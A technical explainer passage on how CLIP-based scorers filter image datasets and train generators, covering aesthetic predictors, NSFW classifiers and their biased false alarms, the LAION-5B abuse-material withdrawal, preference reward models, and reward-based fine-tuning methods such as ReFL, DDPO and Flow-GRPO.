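Despite its name, Aesthetic Predictor V2.5 is a separate open-source project, not a new version of LAION's predictor. It has a similar design but puts the head on top of SigLIP instead of CLIP. Fine-T2I used it to filter photographs. For generated images, Fine-T2I first used it to choose the best of up to three candidates for each prompt, then applied its cutoff score of 5.5.

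*WaiT for the Signal* replaces the ratings with three flattering phrases, such as "a beautiful high quality photograph", and three unflattering ones, such as "an ugly poorly composed image". If $m_+$ and $m_-$ are SigLIP 2's average cosines for the two sets, the score is

$$p=\frac{e^{a m_+}}{e^{a m_+}+e^{a m_-}}$$

and an image stays if $p$ is above 0.05. The description mentions no multiplier $a$. Without one, the filter would do nothing, because $p$ falls to 0.05 only when $m_-$ exceeds $m_+$ by 2.94 and two cosines can never differ by more than 2. The developers presumably used the encoder's own multiplier. At 100, an image fails if the unflattering phrases win by about 0.03. That is a lenient rule, since it keeps many images that match the unflattering phrases better.

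Tencent's *WeLM-Image* used comparisons between images, which avoid the problem of raters using numerical scales differently. People or models judged which of two images was better. The team turned these judgments into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from games, and trained a scorer to reproduce it. Together with filters for resolution, blur, duplicates and safety, the scorer helped cut about 5 billion images to 0.6 billion. It still gives each image a single number, which reflects a model's taste where a model made the comparisons.

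*JoyAI-Image*, from the Chinese retailer JD, combines the most kinds of scorer. Its filter for technical quality includes CLIP-IQA, which is built on CLIP. Later stages keep only images that ArtiMuse, a vision-language model, scores above 60, and then above 65. Such models don't score an image by its cosine similarity to a text or with a linear head, but many use an image encoder that was first trained contrastively with a text encoder.

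JD uses human annotators to make the final selection. They grade each image on aesthetics (50% of the total), amount of visual content (30%) and purity of style (20%). Under the written guide, a single object on a plain background gets zero for content, so the museum's bowls and statues would score badly here too. The annotators also tended to undervalue traditional art such as Chinese ink painting, so JD gave them further training.

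## Flagging unsafe images

LAION trained another head on the same kind of embedding as its aesthetic predictor to estimate how likely an image is to be pornographic. It published these estimates next to the image links in LAION-5B. Papers often use the term NSFW, short for "not safe for work", for the images that such safety classifiers are meant to detect.

### Three classifiers built on CLIP

LAION's detector passes an image's ViT-L/14 embedding through a small three-layer network, which outputs a number from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). LAION found that 3%, or about 175 million, of LAION-5B's images were unsafe by this measure. LAION left them in the dataset and let users decide whether to remove them.

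*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) reports that the detector was trained on about 242,000 images from LAION's data and that LAION didn't say how it chose them. For a related detector, LAION collected 682,000 images, many by searching for images whose embeddings were close to those of keywords for categories such as "porn" and "neutral". If LAION did the same here, the detector's training data partly reflects what CLIP already associated with those words.

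*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) says that LAION reported an accuracy of 0.961 on 3,000 hand-labelled images. That is 117 mistakes, but the figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses. It also depends on how many of the test images were unsafe. If 3% were, as in the whole dataset, a program that called every image safe would have scored 0.97.

The Stable Diffusion safety checker has no trained head. It comes with the free software that many people use to run the generator, and it examines each finished picture. It computes the picture's ViT-L/14 embedding $v$ and compares it with 17 stored text embeddings, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, which stand for unsafe concepts. Each concept has its own threshold $t_k$. The checker blocks the picture if

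$$\cos(v,c_k)>t_k\quad\text{for at least one }k$$

and the user gets a black image instead. The developers published the embeddings without naming the concepts, but El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGuard*, report that all 17 concern nudity.

Q16 flags a broader range of content. Its name comes from question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Q16's developers began with the text embeddings of two sentences, which said roughly that an image is positive or negative. They then adjusted both embeddings to best separate positive from negative images, using 2,941 photographs that people had rated for morality. Photographs rated above 3.5 counted as positive and those below 2.5 as negative, and the developers left the ambiguous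 ones in between out of training.

Q16 gives an image the label whose embedding, $c_+$ or $c_-$, is more similar. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, it flags the image if

$$v\cdot(c_- - c_+)>0$$

Q16 is a linear head, like the aesthetic predictor, with weights initialized from CLIP's text embeddings of sentences. LAION ran Q16 on LAION-5B alongside its own detector and warned that Q16 may also flag Halloween costumes and scenes from films, games and comics.

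### False alarms about people

Leu and colleagues ran LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker on photographs that should contain nothing unsafe, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. The photographs were captioned web images from Google Conceptual Captions and everyday scenes from MS COCO. Annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people shown, and for the web images also their age. The researchers used only images in which everyone belonged to the same group, about 11,000 from each collection for the gender comparison. They counted an image as flagged by LAION's detector if it scored above 0.7.

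The table gives the percentage of images flagged.

| Apparent group | LAION detector, web images | Stable Diffusion checker, web images | LAION detector, MS COCO | Stable Diffusion checker, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 18.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Men | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Lighter skin | 8.4 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Darker skin | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Aged 0–14 | 1.2 | 9.1 | – | – |
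| Aged 15–29 | 12.3 | 6.8 | – | – |
| Aged 30–64 | 3.5 | 4.0 | – | – |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.0 | 5.8 | – | – |

On the web images, LAION's detector flagged women 28 times as often as men. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Some of the web images may have been suggestive, in which case fewer of the flags were false alarms, but the detector also flagged women six times as often as men in MS COCO. It wrongly flagged one of 11,685 photographs without people.

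To see what set off the detector, Leu and colleagues hid random parts of an image and measured how the score changed. The score depended mostly on faces, especially women's. In one picture, the detector responded to a woman's face rather than to the much less clothed man beside her. A likely cause is that most of the pornography in the training data shows women, so a head trained to separate pornography from other pictures learns to use a woman's face as evidence. An older classifier without CLIP also flagged women more often (1.2% compared with 0.2%), so the problem isn't specific to contrastive encoders like CLIP.

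The Stable Diffusion checker shows much less of a gender gap, but it makes some mistakes the other classifiers don't. It flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts with no people in them. It also flagged 1.1% of the photographs without people. An object's shape seems to be enough to bring an image's embedding close to one of the 17 concepts.

The gap between skin tones is harder to interpret because the audit didn't separate skin tone from gender. If the pictures of lighter-skinned people include more women, that would raise their rate. But at the rates in the table, the share of women would have to be 36 percentage points higher to produce the whole 6.4-point gap on the web images.

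The paper's text names the wrong classifier as having the highest rate for children, so the figures above follow the paper's data. Many of the flagged pictures showed babies in nappies. A social network that blocks such a picture makes a mistake, but a developer might reasonably leave it out of an image generator's training data.

Filtering a dataset with LAION's detector would remove a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. The web images in the audit include 175 pictures of men for every 100 of women, and removing everything the detector flagged would raise the 175 to about 214. In the DataComp audit, the similarity filter raised the number from 126 to 139, a much smaller change. A developer who applies both filters may lose a disproportionate share of the pictures of women at each step.

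### False alarms about art

People disagree about which nude paintings and photographs are acceptable. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, assumed that all artistic nudity is safe and tested three classifiers on it, none of them based on CLIP. The artists' campaign Don't Delete Art supplied 143 contemporary works that online platforms had removed. Each classifier flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of these. All three agreed on only 60 works, flagging 5 and passing 55. On 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, each classifier flagged between 7.4% and 35.8%.

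The classifier that flagged the least art also missed the most pornography. It caught 72.2% of a set of pornographic images from Reddit, while the other two caught about 95%. Fine-tuning on WikiArt nudes and pornography didn't solve the problem either. Afterwards, all three classifiers passed only about 60% of the removed works, though the most lenient one had passed 78.5% before fine-tuning.

Riccio and colleagues then tried CLIP without further training, comparing each image with five phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography. It passed 84.7% of the removed works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, and caught 82.8% of the pornography. It beat the most lenient classifier on all three sets but missed about four times as much pornography as the strictest. CLIP probably does well because web pages describe artistic nudes and pornography in different words, so a work gets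 through more easily if it looks like what websites call art.

### What the classifiers miss

To measure how often a filter misses unsafe images, researchers need examples, which are unpleasant to label and sometimes illegal to own. Qu and colleagues searched LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, with 158 keywords. Three members of the team labelled the results as safe or unsafe, using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. They discarded unclear images, which left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

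The benchmark reports F1, which combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, and recall $R$ is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table compares the three CLIP-based classifiers with GPT-4V, a vision-language judge that OpenAI released in 2023. A dash means that Qu and colleagues considered the category outside that classifier's scope.

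| Category | Q16 | LAION detector | Stable Diffusion checker | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | – | 0.738 | 0.785 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | – | – | 0.839 |
| Violence | 0.648 | – | – | 0.738 |
| Deception | 0.652 | – | – | 0.673 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | – | – | 0.780 |
| Hate | 0.533 | – | – | 0.423 |
| Health | 0.498 | – | – | 0.492 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | – | – | 0.590 |
| Political | 0.482 | – | – | 0.780 |
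| Harassment | 0.475 | 0.449 | – | 0.681 |
| Spam | – | – | – | 0.537 |

The biggest gap is that LAION's detector and the Stable Diffusion checker offer almost no protection against unsafe images that aren't sexual. To cover more categories, researchers often pair Q16 with a separate nudity detector. One such pair reached an F1 of 0.665 over the categories it covered.

In the hate category, where scores were low, Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Given the F1 scores, these rates imply that only about 15% of the images in the category were hateful, so even a modest false-alarm rate sharply lowers precision. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless images, the same error rates would give both classifiers an F1 of about 0.75, so hate may be less exceptional than the table suggests. Which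 classifier is better depends on whether a miss or a false alarm is worse. Both missed 58 of the hateful images, including some with well-known neo-Nazi and antisemitic symbols.

Both sexual-content classifiers did worse on AI-generated pictures than on images from the web. The F1 of LAION's detector fell from 0.783 to 0.678, and that of the Stable Diffusion checker fell from 0.833 to 0.727. The drop matters more for the checker, since it normally screens only AI-generated pictures. Q16's F1 also fell for hateful images, from 0.641 to 0.336, but rose for shocking ones, from 0.630 to 0.836.

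Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, tested all three designs on the same 1,000 images of nudity. LAION's detector missed 2.7%, the Stable Diffusion checker 13.6% and Q16 71.5%. Q16's high miss rate is unsurprising because its training images were about harm and unfairness, and it shows that "unsafe" means little without a list of what a classifier covers. The test had no safe images, so it couldn't measure the false alarms that came with the LAION detector's low miss rate. Leu and colleagues' audit found a large number of these on images of women.

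### Harmful text beside harmless images

A training pair can also be harmful because of its text, which none of these classifiers takes as input. Birhane and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier on the texts of 12.8 million pairs from the English part of LAION-5B. Among pairs whose image scored at least 0.5 on LAION's detector, it rated 6.25% of the texts as probably hateful. Among pairs with a lower image score, it still gave that rating to 0.24%. Some of these texts described sexual violence against women but were paired with inoffensive images.

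Hateful texts are rarer among pairs whose images weren't flagged as unsafe, but there are far more of those pairs. The classifier rated 0.344% of all texts in the sample as hateful, and removing every pair with an unsafe image would leave about two thirds of those texts in the dataset. In the full English part of LAION-5B, that would be more than 5 million pairs. The hate-speech classifier also makes mistakes, and because so few texts are hateful, false alarms could account for a good part of the total. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering by both image and text.

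DataComp filtered both before releasing its pool, CommonPool. Hong and colleagues nevertheless estimate that about 130 million of the pool's 12.8 billion samples, roughly 1%, come from websites classed as sexual. The estimate is based on websites rather than individual images, and pornographic sites also contain logos, banners and portraits. It therefore gives a rough idea of how much material needs a second check, but not of how many explicit images the classifiers missed.

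### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION had used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal images during collection, but this filter had missed the ones Thiel found. The NSFW detector only scored the images that stayed in the dataset and did not remove any itself. LAION then withdrew the dataset.

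In 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied lists of known links to such material and lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from images and used to identify them. LAION removed 2,236 links that matched these lists. The removals cover material the two organizations knew of up to July 2024. They don't affect models already trained on the old version.

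Matching hashes suits this task because the material is extremely rare and people should handle it as little as possible. About one in 2.6 million links was removed. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless image in 10,000 would produce 585,000 false alarms over the whole dataset, which people would have to review. A hash match means that specialists have already examined the image, so the dataset's maintainers don't need to view or store it. They also don't need illegal images to train a classifier.

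But a list of hashes can't identify an image that nobody has reported yet. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to exclude legal pornography or violence, because no list of such images could be complete. Classifiers can score new images, but they make the errors described above. Developers of large datasets need both methods, including a hash check on images that get a low score from the classifier.

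### What developers use now

LAION's detector has outlasted the original dataset. *NSFW Classifier*, a page in NVIDIA's 2026 documentation for its NeMo Curator toolkit, describes the detector as a tool for filtering training images, and NVIDIA's software downloads the weights from LAION's repository. The detector uses the same ViT-L/14 embedding as LAION's aesthetic predictor, which NVIDIA also packages, so a developer who has computed the embedding for one score can get the other with almost no extra computation. NVIDIA advises users to review a sample of scores before choosing a threshold. That review would have to compare pictures of men and women to reveal the gap that Leu and colleagues found.

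Vision-language judges are the main alternative. A developer can give a judge a written policy and change the policy without training a new model. The results depend on the prompt's wording, though. GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues simply asked whether an image was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when they included definitions. GPT-4V also cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images. At that price, checking LAION-5B would have cost $117 million.

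Computing time is a weaker objection to judges now, since a small one such as UniFilter can process images about as fast as a CLIP filter. Judges have also become more capable since 2023, and the best one in Delisle and Perona's test clearly beat the contrastive encoders. This advantage should help with images whose harm depends on who is doing what to whom, although the test contains no unsafe images.

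CLIP's embeddings may hold more information about safety than the older classifiers use. Qu and colleagues trained new linear heads on CLIP, one for each of their 11 categories, and fine-tuned an open vision-language model, LLaVA, on the same images. On held-out images from the benchmark, the heads reached an F1 of 0.859 and LLaVA 0.844, both well above GPT-4V's 0.717. On five datasets from other sources, the heads fell to 0.752 while LLaVA stayed at 0.836. A linear head takes little compute and may therefore do well for a developer who has labelled examples of the same kind of images they need to filter, but a fine-tuned vision-language model seems safer for a pool of unknown content.

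## Training image generators to raise a score

Besides filtering existing images, developers can use a score to train the generator to produce more images that score highly. Raw similarity is a weak target because it measures little besides the match to the prompt, and an aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt. Most researchers therefore start with a preference reward model, which is trained to score images using people's choices between generated images.

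### From choices to a reward

PickScore is a CLIP model that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained further on such choices. The score of prompt $x$ and image $y$ is the usual product of their embeddings times CLIP's multiplier $a$:

$$s(x,y)=a\,E_{\text{text}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(y)$$

The model's estimate of the probability that a person who sees two images for the same prompt picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

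$$\hat p_1=\frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)}+e^{s(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2))}}$$

Training lowers $-\log\hat p$ for the chosen image. If the person declares a tie, training pushes both probabilities towards one half. Suppose the two images have cosines of 0.22 and 0.21 with the prompt, and $a$ is 100. The scores then differ by 1, so the model gives the first image a 73% chance of being chosen. If the cosines differed by 0.03, that chance would be 95%.

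This loss has the same form as CLIP's original one but compares two images instead of thousands. Because both images come from the same prompt, the encoder has to learn finer differences than it would need to distinguish images in a random batch from the web. Kirstain and colleagues also tried adding the other images in the batch to the comparison, hoping to preserve more of CLIP's general ability, but accuracy on held-out choices fell from 70.5% to 65.2%.

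The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score of 22 need not mean the same quality for a portrait as for a street scene.

### Who chose, and by what rules

Kirstain and colleagues collected users' choices through a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user kept choosing until they changed the prompt. The team found users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and let them judge by their own taste. PickScore's training data contains 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users, covering 37,523 prompts. Because some prompts recur very often, training gives less weight to comparisons with more common prompts.

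Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, hired 57 people instead, 50 to rank images and 7 to check the rankings. To train their scorer, HPSv2, they collected one person's ranking of four images for each of 107,515 prompts. Each ranking gives six pairs, for a total of 645,090 training comparisons. These carry less information than the same number of separate choices. The team calls the annotators experts in one table but describes them in the text as average people with no training in art.

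Most of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. About 28.5% of DiffusionDB's prompts mention the art site ArtStation, and 15% name the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences without such additions.

Under their written guidelines, an image with better aesthetics and fewer distortions should rank above one that fits the prompt better. Prompt fit should decide the ranking only when two images look about equally good. For "a cat with two horns on its head", a well-drawn cat with elf ears should rank above a blurred, badly distorted cat.

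*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on BLIP, a vision-language model that uses cross-attention, which lets the text network draw on features from different parts of the image as it processes the words. A small network then turns the result into a score. Unlike the other two scorers, ImageReward is therefore not purely contrastive, since it doesn't reduce the image and the text to one vector each and compare them. A CLIP-based version trained on the same choices predicted 63.0% of held-out choices correctly, compared with 65.1% for the BLIP version. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that BLIP's cleaner training data may explain part of the gap.

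ImageReward's annotators, who worked through a professional labelling company, ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. Before ranking, they graded each image from 1 to 7 on its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality, and ticked boxes for specific faults. Distorted bodies were the most common fault, at about 21%. The instructions usually put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt, but an image that matched the prompt clearly better could rank higher if it was only slightly worse in the other respects.

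Both sets of paid annotators were thus told to overlook some departures from the prompt. A generator trained on their choices can score higher with a polished picture that nearly matches the prompt than with a clumsy one that matches it exactly. PickScore has a similar tendency without any such rule. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often picks a more attractive image than CLIP does, sometimes one that matches the prompt less closely.

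### Abuse material among the preferred images

In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues audited the Pick-a-Pic data. They drew ten random samples of 1,000 comparisons, kept the image the user preferred in each comparison, and used software to list the objects in these images. Among the preferred images, they found child sexual abuse material, pornography and sexualised pictures of women, girls and children.

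The prompts behind the examples they show didn't ask for sexual content. Kirstain and colleagues had screened prompts with a list of forbidden phrases, which can't catch nudity that the generator adds unprompted. The app's design may have made this worse, because users had to judge the current pair before they could see a new image, and even a choice between two bad images counted as a preference.

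Kirstain and colleagues took the dataset offline when the auditors told them about the abusive images in it. PickScore had already been trained on it, and training on a preferred image raises the scores of similar images. It is unknown how much the abusive images affected PickScore's scores. Researchers still use the dataset's first version, possibly in a cleaned copy. For example, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) trained on the choices of the dataset's 631 most active users.

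### How well the scores predict choices

The table gives the percentage of choices that each scorer predicted correctly on three test sets. The Pick-a-Pic figures come from Kirstain and colleagues, and the rest come from Wu and colleagues.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2's test set | ImageReward's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14, no further training | 60.8 | 65.1 | 57.1 |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 76.8 | 57.4 |
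| ImageReward | 61.1 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 79.8 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 | – | 83.3 | 65.7 |
| Another person | 68.0 | 78.1 | 65.3 |
| Guessing | 56.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Guessing scores above 50% on Pick-a-Pic because its test gives partial credit for ties.

On HPSv2's test set, LAION's aesthetic predictor picks the image people preferred 76.8% of the time, more than 11 percentage points better than CLIP, even though it has no access to the prompt. On Pick-a-Pic it does no better than chance. The test images probably explain much of the difference. HPSv2's test set includes images from nine generators of very different quality and some real photographs, and annotators were told to prioritize looks. Pick-a-Pic's images come from a few good generators, so they differ less in general polish. What a preference score measures therefore depends on which images people compared.

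Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman, but the people it beat were friends and colleagues of the researchers, who had to guess from a short prompt what a stranger wanted. Its 2.5-point lead is also small for a test with only 500 examples. A scorer that learns from thousands of people can beat one person by predicting the more popular choice. On ImageReward's test set, two people agree 65.3% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of the majority choice could match an individual at most 78% of the time. The best scorer on that set reaches 65.7%, so scorers can probably still improve. HPSv2's 83.3% is slightly inflated because Wu and colleagues tuned the training settings on the same test set.

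### How a generator makes an image

Diffusion generators, such as the early versions of Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and remove it in a few dozen steps. During training, a network learns to remove noise that was added to real images, using their captions as a guide. Flow generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, mix each training image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$, and the network learns to predict the direction $x_1-x_0$. To generate an image, they start from noise and follow the predicted direction backwards in small steps. A flow generator normally produces the same image whenever the prompt and starting noise are the same, while many diffusion samplers add a little fresh noise at each step.

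### Choosing among outputs and starting points

Developers can use a score without any retraining by generating several images and keeping the one that scores highest. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, using five starting noises and 20 ways of adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Human judges preferred the image with the highest PickScore to an ordinary image 71.4% of the time, to the image with the highest CLIP score 71.3% of the time, and to the image with the highest aesthetic score 85.1% of the time. The last figure suggests that selecting by aesthetics alone gave worse results than using an ordinary image.

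The gain from each additional image shrinks quickly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 images scores on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.8 above, and the best of 100 scores 2.5 above. The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of images.

A more directed search adjusts the starting noise. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes one such method, DOODL. It generates an image, works out how the score would change with each number in the starting noise, shifts the noise in the direction that raises the score, and generates again. ReNO, a later method, does this with generators that need only one step, so each round takes much less computation. Because the generator's weights stay the same, the user has to repeat the search for every new image.

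### Passing the gradient back through the scorer

Training the generator shifts that work to the developer. Since a CLIP-based scorer and a generator are both neural networks, a program can calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change with a small change in each of the generator's weights. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps along the gradient to raise the score.

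Calculating the exact gradient is difficult because the program has to keep the intermediate results of every denoising step in memory. According to *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this would take about a terabyte of graphics memory for a single image with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 50 steps.

Xu and colleagues found a shortcut. They watched how ImageReward's scores developed over 40 denoising steps and saw that, after about 30, good and bad images were already distinguishable. Their method, ReFL, has four steps:

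1. The generator denoises from random noise to a randomly chosen late step, between 30 and 40, without storing anything for the gradient.
2. It takes one more step, this time storing the intermediate results, and jumps straight to an estimate of the finished image.
3. ImageReward scores the estimate.
4. The program passes the gradient back through the scorer and that single step, and updates the generator.

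Between these updates, the generator trains on ordinary image-text pairs so that it doesn't drift too far towards the reward. Xu and colleagues chose the step at random because training became unstable when they always used the last one.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* introduced DRaFT, which passes the gradient back through the sampling steps. Limiting the gradient to the last few steps saves memory but biases the gradient, because the early steps, which lay out the composition, no longer contribute to it. Ren and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way on an aesthetic score and found that training failed more badly when the gradient covered fewer steps. In the worst case, a generator trained with such a limited gradient outputs pure noise.

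### Learning from scored samples

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the scorer's gradient altogether. Their method, DDPO, treats each denoising step as a decision and gives a reward only for the finished image. With $p_\theta$ for the generator's probability of taking a particular step and $c$ for the prompt, the direction of the update is the average over many generated images of

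$$r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

Each step is a draw from a normal distribution around the network's prediction $\mu_\theta$, with variance $\sigma_t^2$, so that

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

The update therefore moves the network's predictions towards the random steps that led to images with high rewards. If noise made a portrait sharper and raised its score, the network learns to make that change itself.

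This approach works with any number that a program can attach to an image. Black and colleagues trained a generator to make images that compress into small files, which captions almost never mention and a user can't request in a prompt. They also used LAION's aesthetic predictor as a reward, and trained on as many as 398 prompts at once. DDPO beat an older approach in which the generator retrains on its own outputs, with more weight on those that scored well. (DRaFT's developers found that Black and colleagues' original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug, and used corrected results for their own comparison.)

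DDPO's updates are noisier because it learns from only one number per image, while a gradient through the scorer gives the effect of every pixel on the score. Ren and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between memory and variance, and propose a method that combines the two kinds of gradient.

### A group-relative update

For flow generators, the usual method is now a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers first used to train language models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to images. *DanceGRPO*, from the same year, applies GRPO to both diffusion and flow models, for images and video.

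Liu and colleagues first had to add randomness, because a flow generator that takes the same path every time has no alternatives to learn from. They add noise at each step and correct the step's direction to keep the overall distribution of images the same. To save time, the generator takes only 10 steps per image during training and returns to 40 afterwards.

For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images. Each image's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

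$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four images score 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32. The mean is 0.29 and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03^2+0.01^2+0.01^2+0.03^2}{4}}\approx0.0224$$

so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the steps behind the last two images more likely and those behind the first two less likely, and the best and worst images count three times as much as the middle ones. A cap on how much each step's probability can change limits the effect of any one group.

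Some prompts score higher than others whatever the generator does, and subtracting the group's mean removes that difference. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify meaningless differences. If the four scores were 0.2897, 0.2899, 0.2901 and 0.2903, the advantages would be exactly the same as in the first example. Differences of 0.0002 in cosine, far too small to reflect anything a person would notice, would produce a full-size update. Errors in the scorer also matter more at this scale. Text in an image that repeats the caption adds about 0.03 to CLIP's score, which in the first example would move the worst image ahead of the second-worst.

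### The penalty for drifting

A generator trained only to raise a score can get worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the generator departs from its original version. In simplified form, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. For a single step with added noise, it is the squared distance between the two networks' predictions, divided by twice the variance of the noise.

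The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the generator could represent any distribution of images, the best solution would be

$$p(x_0\mid c)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,e^{r(x_0,c)/\beta}$$

If two images were equally likely before training and their cosines differ by 0.02, the higher-scoring one becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other when $\beta$ is 0.01, and about 485 million times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.001. GRPO complicates this calculation because it rescales each group's scores, so its $\beta$ weighs the penalty against advantages rather than cosines.

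When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, measured image quality stayed about the same, but the images became much less varied. Training with the penalty took longer but reached similarly high rewards.

### What training gained

Human judges compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after ReFL training. The trained version won 58.8% of the time on 466 prompts from real users and 58.5% of the time on 90 prompts designed to be difficult. Xu and colleagues also tried other training methods with the same reward model. When they fine-tuned the generator on its own best outputs, its win rate fell from 49.9% after one round to 21.0% after three. Even with the same reward model, whether people see an improvement can depend on the training method.

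Flow-GRPO's largest gains came from rewards that use no contrastive encoder. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95%. Its accuracy at writing requested text on signs rose from 59% to 92%. An object detector supplied the first reward and a comparison of letters the second. For counting, the reward is

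$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{made}}-N_{\text{asked}}|}{N_{\text{asked}}}$$

so a picture of four apples in response to a request for three earns 0.67. For text, it is the share of characters that need no correction, and a sign that says "COFEE" instead of "COFFEE" earns 0.83.

These rewards measure several things that contrastive encoders handle badly, such as counting. A similarity score would do little to train a generator to draw three apples rather than four. The GenEval result covers only a narrow range of prompts, though, because Liu and colleagues trained on prompts from the same templates as the test prompts, removing only duplicates.

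*Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) reports more fully what changed after training with a contrastive reward. It trained two fast generators, MeanFlow and sCM, with PickScore as the only reward, then scored their images with other models. The table shows results for MeanFlow with 15 sampling steps and sCM with 2. All rows except the first use DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts.

| Scorer | MeanFlow before | MeanFlow after | sCM before | sCM after |
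|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, training task | 21.44 | 23.32 | 20.30 | 23.24 |
| PickScore | 22.23 | 23.76 | 21.41 | 23.57 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.65 | 6.30 | 5.39 | 6.04 |
| DeQA, technical quality | 4.32 | 4.43 | 3.43 | 3.78 |
| ImageReward | 0.69 | 1.22 | 0.56 | 1.20 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.02 | 3.34 | 2.62 | 3.21 |

MeanFlow's score on the training task rose by 1.88. Under PickScore's formula, a gap of that size between two images with the same prompt corresponds to an 87% chance that a person would pick the higher-scoring one. The other scores rose too, including that of ImageReward, which has a different design and different raters, so it is less likely that the generators only learned quirks of PickScore. This doesn't replace a test with people, because the scorers may share biases, such as rating polished pictures higher than users would. The aesthetic score rose even though nobody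 trained for it, and MeanFlow's pictures now average above 6. If that score comes from version 2 of LAION's predictor, only about 0.5% of LAION's English-captioned web images reach that level.

Newer algorithms mostly reach similar scores faster. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Flow-GRPO at 0.95 on GenEval after 5,600 training steps and TempFlow-GRPO at 0.97 after 3,800. A third method, AWM, matches Flow-GRPO's results 8 to 24 times as fast. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, since at least one method's PickScore is on a different scale.

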